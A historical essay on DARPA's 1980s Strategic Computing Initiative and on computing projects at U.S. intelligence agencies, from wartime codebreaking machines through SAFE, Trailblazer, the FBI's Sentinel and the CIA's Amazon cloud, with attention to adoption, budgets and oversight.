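Cooper, who had run a NASA space centre, favoured demand pull, in which a user's need sets the goals for research. He thought Congress would pay only for named products with dates attached. In September 1983, while Kahn was in the hospital, Cooper asked Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly hired from Xerox, to rewrite the plan around military applications. Kahn found the result "inflammatory" but agreed to add the timelines Cooper wanted, on condition that the document named no author.

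The plan of 28 October 1983 contained both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timelines, although they described different ways of running a program. Under the pyramid, managers should wait to see which research succeeded before deciding what to build with it, while under the timelines they should first decide what to build and then make the researchers deliver the parts on schedule. Kahn and Cooper never settled which approach was right, and both left DARPA in 1985.

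Cooper's approach also meant that work on the applications began at about the same time as the research that was supposed to supply them. An engineer designing the robot vehicle in 1984 could either leave a gap for a vision program that did not exist yet or buy an inferior one. According to a July 1983 draft, success depended on "technological breakthroughs", but nobody can schedule those. Some computer scientists outside the program objected that such systems could not be made reliable, but most of the field welcomed the new money.

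### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The plan described an unmanned scout vehicle that could travel 50 kilometres cross-country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It would choose a route, recognise landmarks, steer around obstacles, observe its target and report back. DARPA estimated that the vision system would need 10 to 100 billion computer instructions per second, while the machines of 1983 could execute 30 to 40 million. The computers also had to weigh less than 500 pounds and use less than a kilowatt of power.

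The vehicle also needed an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists, such as "if the object ahead is a tree, go around it". The planners wanted it to have about 6,500 rules and run 7,000 rules per second. Expert systems of the time had around 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 per second.

Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, made the schedule hard on purpose. He asked vision researchers what they could achieve and when, and then "sort of added twenty percent". They protested, and the compromise was still harder than they thought reasonable.

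In August 1984, DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle. The universities and smaller firms that were to invent its vision software signed their contracts later, from January 1985 until well into 1986. DARPA also scheduled an extra public demonstration for May 1985, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. Martin Marietta's engineers had no time to wait for new research, so they bought most of the parts ready-made.

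In the first version, a video camera on the front filmed the road, and a program found the edges of the pavement and calculated a line down the middle. A second program checked whether this line was plausible by comparing it with previous ones, and a third steered along it. The vehicle moved faster than its computers could process the pictures, so it had to estimate part of its path. The rules of the demonstration allowed it to drive without vision for up to a quarter of the distance. In May 1985 it covered 1,016 metres of road in 1,060 seconds, about walking pace, and used its vision for 870 of them.

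In more realistic conditions, the vision system mistook shadows and repaired patches of asphalt for features of the road, and low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the surface also caused trouble. Maryland researchers wrote one road-following program that assumed the ground was flat, another that handled hills but not curves, and a third that handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Martin needed a program that would work on its own test track on the day of a demonstration, and chose one on that basis. One contractor's software for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a parking lot.

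Preparing for demonstrations also limited researchers' access to the vehicle. It was supposed to be a shared test bed for universities to try their programs, but Martin ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration and had little time for anyone else's experiments. Martin's computers also used a different operating system from the universities' and had no connection to ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet.

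The vehicle's performance did improve. In the summer of 1987 it drove across open country on a route it had planned itself, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks. One day that November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on the road, with a top speed of 20, and steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8. The next day, a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project. One of them, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, praised the engineers but called the program "too much demo-driven". DARPA abandoned the remaining targets and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988.

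DARPA chose a land vehicle after learning that the Navy already had secret research on underwater ones. The Army did not object, but it had no stated requirement for a robot scout. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would have made it an easy target. He had misunderstood the purpose of a research machine, but his complaint suggests how little the Army had been involved.

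A cheaper project at Carnegie Mellon lasted longer. Researchers there wanted their own vehicle, so they fitted a Chevrolet van with computers, sensors and room for graduate students. The van, called NavLab, at first moved at ten centimetres per second. Its successor, an Army utility vehicle equipped in the early 1990s, reached 62 miles an hour on the highway. The successor used neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. The initiative's planners had largely ignored this technique. These vehicles advanced research, but they did not lead to a scout vehicle the Army could use.

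### The Pilot's Associate

The electronic assistant for pilots was meant to monitor the aircraft's condition, assess threats, suggest tactics and revise the mission plan. The pilot would speak to it. DARPA and the Air Force divided the work among five expert systems, and in February 1986 they chose two teams to build competing versions. Lockheed's team received $13.2 million and McDonnell Aircraft's received $8.8 million. The companies added their own money because they hoped the experience would help them win the contract for the next fighter.

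Unlike the Army, the Air Force was enthusiastic. Its laboratory in Ohio did most of the planning, and experienced flight crews advised the engineers throughout. An essay by the Good Science Project, which studies how governments fund research, describes Lockheed's March 1988 demonstration in a simulated cockpit. The system found a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission as conditions changed, advised the pilot on evading an attack and released flares. It needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight, which was too slow for a pilot to use, but the developers expected faster computers to fix this.

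The sources disagree about who decided to prepare the system for real aircraft within three years. According to the Good Science Project, the Air Force made the decision because it was so pleased with the system. Roland and Shiman report that DARPA ordered the change, which shocked people working on the project. A presidential commission had recommended in 1986 that DARPA build more prototypes for use in the field, and the agency was under pressure to show results. Roland and Shiman's account relies heavily on Captain Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist who took part, so it is closer to the events, but Lizza disliked the decision.

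The Pilot's Associate team could no longer risk experiments that might fail. It replaced its flexible software design with a more conservative one to reach the necessary speed. The Air Force called the final demonstration in June 1992 an "unqualified success", but Lizza thought the project had failed and that the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No air unit was using a Pilot's Associate by the end of the decade.

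### The naval expert systems

The Navy had two projects, one on land and one at sea. The larger was at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor, where officers tracked which ships were ready for duty and decided where to send them. If a destroyer broke down, for example, the staff had to find another ship with suitable equipment and crew, and work out how moving that ship would affect other plans.

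DARPA and the Navy planned five expert systems for the headquarters. They set up a test room near the operations centre and supplied it with the same data the staff received, but isolated it so that a mistake could not affect real ships. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. The test room opened in March 1986, and the first system, FRESH, arrived in June. It monitored the fleet's readiness and suggested how to assign ships. Officers could type questions in ordinary English, using a vocabulary of about 5,000 words.

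By 1987, the Navy was routinely using FRESH, which did in 90 minutes work that normally took the staff 15 hours. The rest of the plan went more slowly. Work on the second expert system, which compared American and enemy forces, began nearly a year late, and work on the other three did not start until 1988. Roland and Shiman credit the program with eventually producing two useful systems and consider it the most successful of the original applications.

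In early 1986, the naval project installed a threat-assessment system on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*. After exercises in May, the Navy judged it useful and sent an improved version on a six-month deployment, although it could not keep up with events in real time. Secrecy made the system hard to develop. Carnegie Mellon's researchers had no security clearances, so they built it with invented data. The Navy added the real data and removed it before returning the software for improvement, so the researchers never saw how their program handled real data.

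It is also uncertain how much AI the Navy got. The system at sea grew out of an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, ZOG, which developed software for running an aircraft carrier below decks. ZOG succeeded technically but never came into practical use. When a colleague asked Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, how much AI was in ZOG, he answered "none". Some researchers stopped considering a program AI once somebody applied it to a practical job, so it is difficult to say how much AI research contributed to any successful system.

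The Army had a better experience with planning software than with the robot vehicle. In 1985 it agreed to share the cost of a system that was meant to cut the time a corps staff needed to prepare a battle plan from three days to two hours. This system was added to the initiative after the original three. Army schools supplied the expert knowledge, and an experimental version tried by an infantry division in Washington State received enthusiastic reviews.

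### DART and the claim that it paid for AI

The initiative's best-known success, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), came late. It helped military planners schedule the transport of troops and supplies. A DARPA program review in March 1990, five months before Iraq invaded Kuwait, included a proposal for AI in transport planning, and American forces were using DART during the Gulf War in 1991. It let planners quickly check whether a plan was feasible. Before issuing orders, they needed to know, for instance, if a division's tanks were due at a port before any ship could carry them.

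DART is famous mainly for the claim that it justified DARPA's spending on AI. Roland and Shiman write that it "is said to have" contributed enough to the war to justify everything the initiative spent on AI, but they give no source. WordDisk's *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, makes the much larger claim that by 1995 DART had offset all of DARPA's spending on AI over the previous thirty years. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, also refers to thirty years of investment and attributes the claim to DARPA, which paid for the research and had the most to gain from the story.

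The claim that DART repaid the cost of AI research is unproven, and its different versions do not refer to the same amount. The initiative's budget for AI research was about $20 million in 1986 and $23 million in 1987. At that rate, ten years would have cost a little over $200 million, and thirty years of AI research across DARPA would have cost considerably more. One version is also about DART's value in war, while the other compares sums of money. None includes a calculation, which would have to show how many flights or sailings DART saved and how well planners would have managed with their old methods. DART may have been worth a great deal, since moving an army is so expensive that a small improvement can save millions.

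### Speech, vision and parallel computers

The underlying technologies had equally mixed results, though speech recognition made steady progress. A May 1983 draft aimed for systems that could recognise 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a noisy place such as a cockpit. In January 1986, a Carnegie Mellon system recognised 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker, and in 1987 another recognised 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy. Roland and Shiman report that the larger system took ten times as long as the speech itself, whereas the Good Science Project describes it as working in real time. Researchers could measure improvement with standard tests, which helped them keep their funding when DARPA cut other AI work. Some of the technology later reached commercial products.

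Computer vision did much worse. Researchers had hoped for a general program that could interpret any outdoor scene, but every kind of road and light seemed to need its own method. In 1991, Carnegie Mellon's team still reported that no single system could handle all roads.

General expert systems failed for a similar reason. DARPA paid two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build an empty "shell" that could work in any field once somebody filled it with rules. Diagnosing engine faults and planning a fleet's movements turned out to need different kinds of reasoning, and the companies could not combine them in one usable product. The expert systems that succeeded, such as FRESH, were each built for a particular job.

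Parallel computers were the most visible technical success. The Connection Machine, made by a new company, Thinking Machines, contained up to 65,536 small processors. By 1988 its second version could sustain 2 to 10 billion calculations per second on large problems. DARPA placed at least sixteen Connection Machines with various organisations, though other agencies paid for some.

These computers were less useful for AI than the pyramid had implied, for a reason Kahn had explained in 1983. A weather calculation can be divided among processors before it starts, because each can take one region of the map. A program that reasons with rules often cannot be divided in advance, because the result of one step determines the next. The machines therefore suited scientists with large numerical problems better than they suited the designers of the robot vehicle.

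Software also lagged because managers chose to protect hardware. Stephen Squires, who ran the research on parallel computers, lost more than a third of his planned budget in 1986. He cut the money for building computers by less than 4 percent and the rest of his program, which included general software and programming tools, by 86 percent. In 1993, GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, concluded that software was still "too primitive" to make parallel computers useful. Thinking Machines, which built them, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

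### Why the parts never connected

Few managers stayed long enough to join the technologies together. Kahn, Cooper and Conway all left within months of each other in 1985. By 1987, all six officers who had staffed the computing office in early summer 1983 had left. Their successors had different ideas about how to run the program, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight.

| Who or what guided the program | Main idea | What became of it |
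|---|---|---|
| DARPA's tradition | Accept high risks for high rewards | It gave no guidance on fitting projects together |
| Robert Kahn | Follow the most promising research | He kept much of the plan in his head |
| Robert Cooper | Let applications set the goals | Applications started before the technology was ready |
| Lynn Conway | Coordinate through panels and reviews | She came into conflict with Kahn |
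| Ronald Ohlander | Make one contractor in each AI field combine the others' work | He left before completing the plan |
| Saul Amarel | Merge the research and applications offices | He spent much of his two years defending the budget |
| Jack Schwartz | Back whatever is already advancing | He cut AI and favoured parallel computers |
| Stephen Squires | Give a project more money as it proves itself | It worked for computers, but machine intelligence dropped out |

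Ohlander's idea came closest to addressing the problem. In computer vision, Carnegie Mellon was to collect programs from about a dozen research groups, combine them and pass the result to Martin Marietta. But the groups used different computers and programming languages, and software that worked on laboratory images often failed outdoors. Carnegie Mellon eventually found it easier to write its own software. A DARPA manager considered making cooperation a condition of further funding, but decided against it. University researchers also had little reason to spend a year adapting their work to someone else's vehicle when they could be publishing new results.

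Some insiders blame the budget for the initiative's failures. Spending cuts across the federal government reduced its 1986 funding from the $142 million requested to $104 million. Carnegie Mellon got one vehicle instead of a possible five, and several applications never received the parallel computers they expected. But the cuts explain some failures better than others. The AI parts of the program fell furthest short, yet the 1986 cuts mainly affected parallel computers. AI research lost only about 8 percent and had more money in 1987 than before.

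Roland and Shiman put more weight on the nature of the task. They compare the initiative with the Apollo moon program, whose managers could plan because the necessary parts existed or were within reach. When one part of a spacecraft fell behind, they could assign more engineers to it. Strategic Computing's managers could not speed up computer vision this way, because nobody knew how to make it work. Better management might have saved some software, but it could not have produced the missing ideas on schedule.

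### An ending without a review

DARPA never announced that the initiative had failed to produce machine intelligence. It stopped publishing annual reports on the program after 1988. In 1989, Squires prepared a plan for a second phase, but the agency did not release it. When DARPA's director, Craig Fields, testified to Congress about the budget in March 1990, he did not mention Strategic Computing by name. By then the agency was moving its work on fast computers into a new government program, High Performance Computing, which aimed at large scientific calculations. Strategic Computing kept receiving money until 30 June 1993, when it ended without a public statement or an official assessment.

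The failure was not unusual for DARPA, where about 85 percent of projects fail by some estimates. That rate may be reasonable for research that few others would attempt. But the agency had asked for the money by promising specific systems, and nobody required it to explain what became of them. Roland had to file a Freedom of Information Act request in 1998 just to learn the total cost. He received two undated lists of payments totaling $1,000,417,775.68, with no indication of whether the money had been promised or spent.

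DARPA had little to gain from a review. One of its office directors cancelled the historians' contract because he thought a favourable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. Congress could have required a review, and Roland and Shiman argue that it should do so for any project of this size. Without one, later managers had no official record of why the robot vehicle's demonstrations had crowded out research, or of how the naval systems had avoided the same problem. Stories such as the one about DART also went unchecked, because no one had published figures that could confirm or contradict them.

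### Which projects found users

Roland and Shiman conclude that the initiative failed by its own standards because it produced components but never joined them into an intelligent machine. They describe it as "a pot of money used to nourish the technology base", but think it probably spent that money as well as any government research program. The initiative gave university researchers better equipment and a service that made experimental chips, and DARPA estimated in 1988 that it had helped train 100 PhDs.

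The Good Science Project judges the applications more favorably. It argues that they won funding from Congress for research that might otherwise have gone unfunded, and that DARPA's planners predicted the growth of computing power well. It also praises how the Pilot's Associate team built successive versions with advice from future users. Its essay draws on Roland and Shiman's history, so it offers a different judgment of much the same evidence. Both views can be right, because a program can be good for a field of research and still deliver little of what it promised to soldiers.

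FRESH and DART, which did find users, helped staff officers with planning they already did, using data they already had. Neither required anyone to create a new kind of unit or give up a career, so adopting them took little of the organisational change that Horowitz considers a main obstacle. Both also left the decision to a person, so an officer at Pearl Harbor who doubted a suggestion could check it before any ship moved. A robot vehicle had no such check, and would drive into a ditch if it mistook a shadow for a road.

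The Navy had also helped to design and pay for its systems, and its officers tested them where they would use them. The robot vehicle had no such customer. But early support from users was not enough by itself. The Air Force gave the Pilot's Associate money, expert advice and a laboratory's full attention, but pilots needed answers within seconds and more reliability than the software achieved. Work at a headquarters moved more slowly, so an imperfect program could be useful there while its developers improved it.

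DARPA applied part of this experience to its next robot vehicles. Its Demo-II program, begun in 1992, also relied on public demonstrations, but this time the Army shared the cost and the vehicles had an explicit military purpose.

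## What happened when intelligence agencies automated their own work?

Intelligence agencies have mostly automated the work of their own staff, whereas DARPA had to find users for its Strategic Computing projects in other organisations. Agency staff could explain what they needed and sometimes sat in the same building as the programmers, but adoption was often no easier, because the work changed before the program was ready, two agencies had to share one system, or managers preferred a large contractor's design to one their own employees had built.

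### Code-breaking before and during the Second World War

In the 1930s, the U.S. Navy's codebreaking unit, OP-20-G, wanted a machine to run a slow statistical test. In this test, a codebreaker writes one intercepted message above another and counts the positions where the letters match. In random text, about 3.8 percent of positions match. If both messages are in English and use the same key at each position, about 6.7 percent match, because the cipher letters match wherever the original letters do. Codebreakers don't know in advance where the keys line up, so they have to shift one message by a letter and recount, perhaps thousands of times.

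Vannevar Bush, an engineer at MIT who later directed American wartime research, designed the Comparator to do this by reading the messages with light and counting matches electronically. In *An Introduction to a Historic Computer Document*, Burke describes the machine Bush built in 1938 as unreliable, and thinks the Navy gave Bush too little money and support for such a difficult step. The unit entered the war with a handful of IBM punched-card machines instead.

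The war brought OP-20-G millions of dollars but left it no time for experiments, so it built machines that each attacked one cipher or performed one test. The best known was the American Bombe, which searched for the settings of Germany's Enigma cipher machine. It used spinning wheels where a more ambitious design would have used electronic tubes, and it cost about $45,000. The engineers knew that a small change in an enemy cipher could make an expensive machine useless, but waiting for a more flexible design would have left current messages unread.

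British codebreakers took a bigger risk with electronics. Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer, built the Colossus computer in about seven months, although his superiors doubted that so many vacuum tubes could work reliably. Boone and Hearn report in *Cryptology's Role in the Early Development of Computer Capabilities* (2015) that Colossus cut the time to process a message from weeks to hours. Ten of the machines were running by the end of the war.

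### The Pendergrass report

In the summer of 1946, OP-20-G sent a young officer, James Pendergrass, to a course at the University of Pennsylvania on a new kind of computer that could switch tasks by changing its program. Until then, the unit's engineers had assumed that each codebreaking method had to be wired into a machine. Pendergrass wrote a report that showed, step by step, how one programmed computer could do the work of many special machines. He estimated that it would solve a standard Enigma problem in seven minutes, while a Bombe took 20 minutes plus setup time.

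The Navy's Bureau of Ships, which supervised the unit's purchases, was reluctant. Burke estimates that the new machine offered perhaps three times the speed for ten times the cost, and the Bureau wondered whether to let others pay for the early research. It was right to worry about cost. The Navy's Atlas computer was working at the end of 1950, about three and a half years after the first contracts, and its hardware alone cost $950,000, as much as 21 Bombes. The Army's computer, Abner, arrived in spring 1952. General-purpose computers took more than a decade to match the speed of dedicated machines at codebreaking, so the agencies kept buying both. Burke still thinks the improvement in computers during the 1950s proved Pendergrass right.

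In a history published by the National Security Agency (NSA), Boone and Hearn write that American codebreakers "quickly accepted" the idea of electronic computers. That may be true of the codebreakers, but Burke also followed the office that had to approve the money. The Navy had an unusual advantage in using the resulting computer, Atlas. Veterans of OP-20-G founded the company that built it, Engineering Research Associates, and naval staff supervised the work on site, so the builders already understood a job that the Navy could not describe to most companies.

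### Harvest, and what the machines did not solve

The NSA took over the military's codebreaking in 1952. Its largest early computer project was Harvest, which IBM delivered in 1962 and the agency used until 1976. Burke (2002), in *It Wasn't All Magic*, traces such projects to what the computer industry could not or would not do for the NSA. Manufacturers did not want to develop a machine for a single customer, so the agency had to design many of its own. It hoped for a general-purpose computer built around the needs of codebreaking. Harvest only partly met that goal, and Burke calls it a compromise made under intense political pressure.

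Harvest was very good at searching text. In one NSA evaluation, it scanned seven million messages for 7,000 words and phrases in under four hours. This mattered because Soviet ciphers were much harder to break than Enigma, and the NSA could not repeat the wartime successes in the first decades of the Cold War. The agency relied heavily instead on unencrypted text, open voice conversations and records of who was communicating with whom, which required a great deal of data processing even when nobody broke a cipher.

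In *Computers-The Wailing Wall*, Meyer described the work from inside the NSA in the 1950s. Computers did well when they could try every possibility, such as each point in a known key where a message might begin, but badly when the problem required guessing how a cipher worked. Even a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible alphabets. Meyer calculated that trying them all would take more than a trillion years, whereas a person with enough text could solve the cipher quickly by hand.

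His main example is an invented case in which a team wants to find where messages start in a cipher machine's cycle of four million characters. The codebreaker knows nothing about computers, and the programmer has been learning the job for six months. The programmer promises a finished program in three weeks and takes five. The first results are all wrong because of a misunderstanding, dating from the first explanation of the problem, about how one of the machine's wheels moved. Once corrected, the program finds a right answer, and everybody asks for new features. The enlarged program prints thousands of possible answers, far more than the clerks can check. By then the enemy has changed its machine and the team has moved on to other problems, and the programmer finds a clerk bagging the printouts to be burned.

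Meyer's example is invented, so it can't show how often this happened, but he also wrote that delays of two or three years were normal for real programs that changed hands before they were finished. He wrote that "too many answers are worse than none at all", and he thought the most important failure in his example was one of method, because the team had designed a fast search without a good enough way to reject false results.

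### SAFE: one system for two agencies

Most intelligence analysts read reports and write assessments, and until the 1980s they did so largely on paper. According to a CIA brochure, they kept notes in shoeboxes and on index cards, and had to ask to see a colleague's files. Changing the list of subjects on which an analyst received reports could take days. A computer system called Support for the Analysts' File Environment (SAFE) was supposed to deliver each new message to an electronic in-box within minutes. Analysts would also use it to search files, write reports and pass drafts to colleagues.

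The CIA began planning SAFE for its own analysts in 1975. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the armed forces, was planning a separate system. Congress recommended that the two agencies coordinate to save money, and in 1977 their directors agreed to merge the two projects. The CIA's *Consolidated SAFE Project Office* (1977) described a joint office inside the CIA's data-processing department, with about 26 positions for CIA staff and 11 for DIA staff. The CIA would appoint the director and the DIA the deputy. One contractor would build a system for both agencies, due to start operating in March 1983.

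The CIA's and DIA's needs were less similar than this plan implied. Both wanted to handle cables and documents, but the DIA also wanted large structured databases and links to military analysts around the world. In August 1979, the director of central intelligence limited the cost to $75 million. The joint office and its contractor, TRW, later realised that they could not build everything for that sum. The CIA's *SAFE Project Management Plan* (1981) therefore divided the work into six blocks, three for each agency. The CIA would get its first block in December 1982, and the DIA would get its first in January 1984.

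Eight months later, this plan was in trouble too. The CIA's *Background and Questions on Project SAFE* (1982) reported an expected overrun of more than $12 million over three years and a delay of at least six months. TRW planned to stay within that year's budget by removing about 50 people from the project, and one of the memo's questions was what these "extra" people had been doing. TRW had not completed its preliminary design review, but the office still planned to hold the detailed review in March. Projects of this kind normally needed about a year between the two.

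In February 1982, scientific advisers to the CIA's director recommended ending the contract at once. They objected to spending $2 million a month on a design based on early-1970s technology (CIA, *Project SAFE*, 1982). They wanted to start again, with analysts working closely with the designers, but recognised that cancellation might be politically impossible.

The director instead ordered the project to proceed in small steps and use existing products. In June, Fitzwater reported in *SAFE* (1982) that both agencies supported this approach. An interim version of SAFE and a trial mail service already ran on IBM-compatible computers, so the project moved to those machines. TRW stayed on the project, but its new tasks included studying whether available database and mail programs could meet the requirements (CIA, *Meetings at the Ames Building, 17-18 June 1982*, 1982).

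The CIA and DIA both installed a first version of SAFE in early 1983, close to the date planned in 1977, although it did much less than the original design called for. It delivered electronic mail, stored documents and let analysts search the last 90 days of cables. A second version, in 1986, kept all cables indefinitely. The CIA's *Report on SAFE Program* (1987) counted more than 2,000 users at the CIA and 1,200 at the DIA. These numbers suggest wide adoption, but they don't show how often analysts used SAFE or whether it improved their reports.

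### The dispute over the DIA's share

In 1987, the DIA still lacked what it wanted most, an integrated database. It was originally due that fiscal year. In June the joint office expected to finish it in fiscal year 1988, but in July the CIA warned that it might slip to 1989. The CIA's *Support for the Analysts' File Environment (SAFE)* (1987) put the cost at $53.6 million for fiscal year 1987 and $52.5 million for 1988. Even adjusted for inflation, the total for these two years would be almost as much as the 1979 limit for developing and buying the whole system, though the later figures also include maintenance.

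Both agencies wanted to separate, but they disagreed about who should pay for the remaining work. In October, the staff that coordinated the intelligence agencies recommended that the two keep sharing most costs equally until the DIA had its system. *Addendum to SAFE Program Review Report* (Heinz, 1987) collects the arguments that followed.

| Disputed point | The CIA's version | The version of the DIA and the reviewers |
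|---|---|---|
| Who had benefited so far | The DIA had nearly 1,000 analysts on the first version and about 500 on the third, and its database depended on the earlier software | The DIA had helped pay for versions that benefited only the CIA |
| Whether the CIA should keep paying | It had met its obligations, and its own analysts would otherwise get no improvements until at least 1990 | Both agencies had committed themselves to a joint program, and the unfinished parts were mainly the DIA's |
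| Why the DIA could not manage alone | It had failed to build up the staff to run the system | It depended on CIA software with little or no documentation, and the joint office withheld information about contracts and spending |
| What should happen | The CIA would pay about $2 million and leave in October 1988 | The agencies would share costs until the work was finished |

A DIA official told the reviewers that the CIA-led office had given several reasons for withholding the information, including that "these reports contain alarming data". The reviewers called the refusal "outrageous", but they had discussed it only with the DIA. The CIA had a better case about the cost of the DIA's database. Richard Kerr, the head of CIA analysis, wrote, "I sympathize with DIA's problem, but I don't feel responsible for it." The CIA's 30 percent share did not come from a formal agreement. The CIA traced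 it to an unidentified employee's remark that the agency "might" be interested. Nobody could calculate a fair share, because the office had kept no proper record of past costs.

The agencies settled most of these points in January 1988. The DIA had asked to run the joint office within 30 days but accepted a deputy with authority over the DIA's part of the work. To cover a $15.2 million shortfall, the DIA paid $6 million, the CIA paid $5.25 million, and the office cut the rest from the program. The CIA promised to document its software, and the office agreed to open its accounts. The agencies also had to negotiate staffing, because DIA employees needed CIA lie-detector tests. Taylor arranged to speed up two of the tests and to give other newcomers badges for a single building (*Support for the Analyst's File Environment (SAFE)*, 1988).

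The agencies were to separate by October 1989, whether or not the DIA had its database by then. The DIA asked for a promise of extra money if the work was delayed again, but the CIA's deputy director agreed only to consider a request in the 1990 budget.

### Trailblazer and ThinThread

In the late 1990s, the NSA was struggling with the growth of internet and mobile-phone traffic. A small team of its own employees, including the mathematician William Binney, built a system called ThinThread for about $3 million. It selected useful data as it arrived and encrypted Americans' identities until the agency had legal authority to see them. Michael Hayden, who became director in 1999, preferred a larger program, Trailblazer, which relied on outside companies. One of them, SAIC, won a $280 million contract in 2002.

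That September, Binney, two other former NSA employees and a former congressional staff member complained to the Pentagon's Inspector General. The resulting audit, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), supported much of their complaint and warned that the NSA might be developing a less capable system that would take longer and cost significantly more. Hayden told the Senate in 2005 that Trailblazer was hundreds of millions of dollars over budget and years late, and the NSA abandoned it the following year. Outside estimates of the total cost exceed $1 billion.

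Hayden later argued that ThinThread could not have handled the NSA's volume of data, and that the agency's lawyers doubted its legality. Outsiders cannot settle the technical question, because the NSA removed most of the evidence from the public version of the audit. ThinThread had worked in tests, but that does not prove it could have run across the whole agency. The evidence against Trailblazer is much stronger, since even Hayden admitted its delays and overruns. Neither system gave analysts the general tool they had been promised.

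### Virtual Case File and Sentinel

The FBI investigates crimes and also belongs to the intelligence community. In 2001, its agents still depended on paper files and an awkward computer system from the 1990s. The bureau hired SAIC to build the Virtual Case File, which would let agents create, approve and share case documents electronically. After the attacks of 11 September, the FBI's leaders wanted it sooner and with more functions, and the requirements kept changing while SAIC wrote the software.

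SAIC delivered the system in December 2003, and the FBI refused to accept it. The two sides eventually listed 59 problems. An arbitrator attributed 40 of them to SAIC's errors and 19 to changes in what the FBI had asked for. Agents in New Orleans tried a reduced version in early 2005, but the bureau then abandoned the project after spending $170 million.

Its replacement, Sentinel, began in 2006 under Lockheed Martin, with a budget of $425 million and a planned finish in December 2009. By August 2010, the FBI had spent $405 million and received two of the four planned phases. An outside review estimated that finishing on the same plan would take six more years and at least $351 million. The bureau took over the work itself, cut contract staff from about 220 to 40, and had the team produce working software every two weeks. Sentinel opened to all employees in July 2012.

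This time the FBI adopted the system, because employees had to use Sentinel to manage their cases. In a 2014 survey by the Justice Department's Inspector General, most users thought it had improved their work, but only 42 percent of those who used its search function said they often got the results they needed. Searching old cases had been one of the main reasons for replacing the paper files.

### The CIA buys a commercial cloud

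In 2013, the CIA chose Amazon to provide computing and storage for the intelligence agencies, under a contract worth up to $600 million over ten years. Amazon would run a copy of its commercial cloud on government premises, cut off from the public internet. Agencies would pay for what they used instead of each building its own data centre.

IBM, which had offered a lower price, protested. GAO, which also judges contract disputes, found faults in the CIA's comparison of the bids and recommended that it reopen the competition. A federal judge overruled that recommendation in October 2013, and the service opened the following summer. CIA officials later reported that staff could get new computing capacity in minutes instead of months. They were defending their own decision, and there is little public evidence of what analysts did with the service. But the CIA evidently wanted more of it, because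 in 2020 it awarded a much larger successor contract to five companies. Language models later became available on classified networks through commercial clouds of this kind.

### Joint programs and commercial products

SAFE's joint management caused problems that a single agency would not have had, such as the argument over cost shares and the lie-detector tests. But Trailblazer and the Virtual Case File belonged to single agencies and did worse, so sharing cannot be the main reason intelligence software fails. The Amazon cloud also served many agencies, but each could run its own programs on the same computers, so they did not have to agree on one design for their analysts' work. Under SAFE, the agencies tried to share the analysts' tools, where they had less in common.

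An agency can benefit from a commercial product when its needs resemble those of a business, as they do for mail and storage. Existing software helped SAFE reach its users after the custom design ran into trouble, and the cloud opened quickly because Amazon had already built the product for other customers. Nobody sold a machine for breaking Soviet ciphers, so the NSA had to pay for its own. Commercial parts also didn't keep Sentinel on schedule, since Lockheed used many of them and still fell behind. The project's progress improved when the FBI took direct control and began testing small pieces of the system with users.

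Horowitz's theory helps explain why the cloud met less resistance than the FBI's case-management systems. The cloud changed where programs ran but left analysts' work much the same, while the FBI's systems changed how every agent wrote, approved and searched for documents.

### Oversight and secrecy

Every one of these projects had some outside scrutiny, but the reviewers had very different powers and information.

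| Project | Main outside check | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | The Navy's Bureau of Ships | The codebreakers had to justify the cost before they could buy it |
| SAFE | Congress, scientific advisers and the intelligence community's staff | A merger, a move to existing software and a new division of costs |
| Trailblazer | The Pentagon's Inspector General and congressional committees | A critical classified audit, then cancellation more than a year later |
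| Virtual Case File and Sentinel | The Justice Department's Inspector General, GAO and Congress | Public criticism, cancellation of the first system and closer monitoring of the second |
| Amazon cloud | GAO and a federal court | A review of the bidding, but not of the service's value to analysts |

Congress had recommended the coordination that led to SAFE's merger, but it depended on the agencies to learn the result. A weekly CIA report (1981) mentions a briefing on SAFE for two House intelligence committee staffers, eleven months before the memo on the overrun. By 1987, congressional opinion was one reason to keep the agencies working together. At a meeting that June, an official warned that the committees' staff would not want the joint program to end before the DIA had its database. That year, the intelligence community's leaders also asked the CIA for a study of SAFE's history, which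 is more than DARPA did for Strategic Computing, but they wanted it to focus on "lessons learned, not criticism".

Secrecy made mistakes harder to correct even inside the government. OP-20-G could not discuss its machines at the 1946 computer course, so Pendergrass could learn from the experts there but could not ask them to check his plans. Britain destroyed eight of its ten Colossus machines soon after the war and kept the project secret until the 1970s, which prevented most computer engineers from learning that large electronic machines could be reliable. The joint SAFE office reportedly withheld contract details from the DIA, even though the DIA was paying for part of the work and its staff had security clearances.

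Some of this secrecy protected sources and methods. Pendergrass's report, for example, explained how to break particular ciphers. But agencies have also withheld information that seems merely awkward. In December 2011, the CIA released its 1987 report on SAFE without the paragraphs on user numbers and late deliveries. A month later it released a copy that included them.

The FBI's failures were easier to correct because most of the evidence about them was public. While the FBI was still building Sentinel, the Justice Department's Inspector General published a series of reports with figures that Congress and the press could use. The people who challenged Trailblazer had to go through classified channels, and the audit that supported them stayed secret until after the NSA had abandoned the program. In 2007, FBI agents investigating a leak about a different NSA program searched the homes of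 all four people who had signed the complaint. In 2010, prosecutors charged Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had helped the auditors, under the Espionage Act. They dropped those charges the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

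## How did machine learning get into military targeting?

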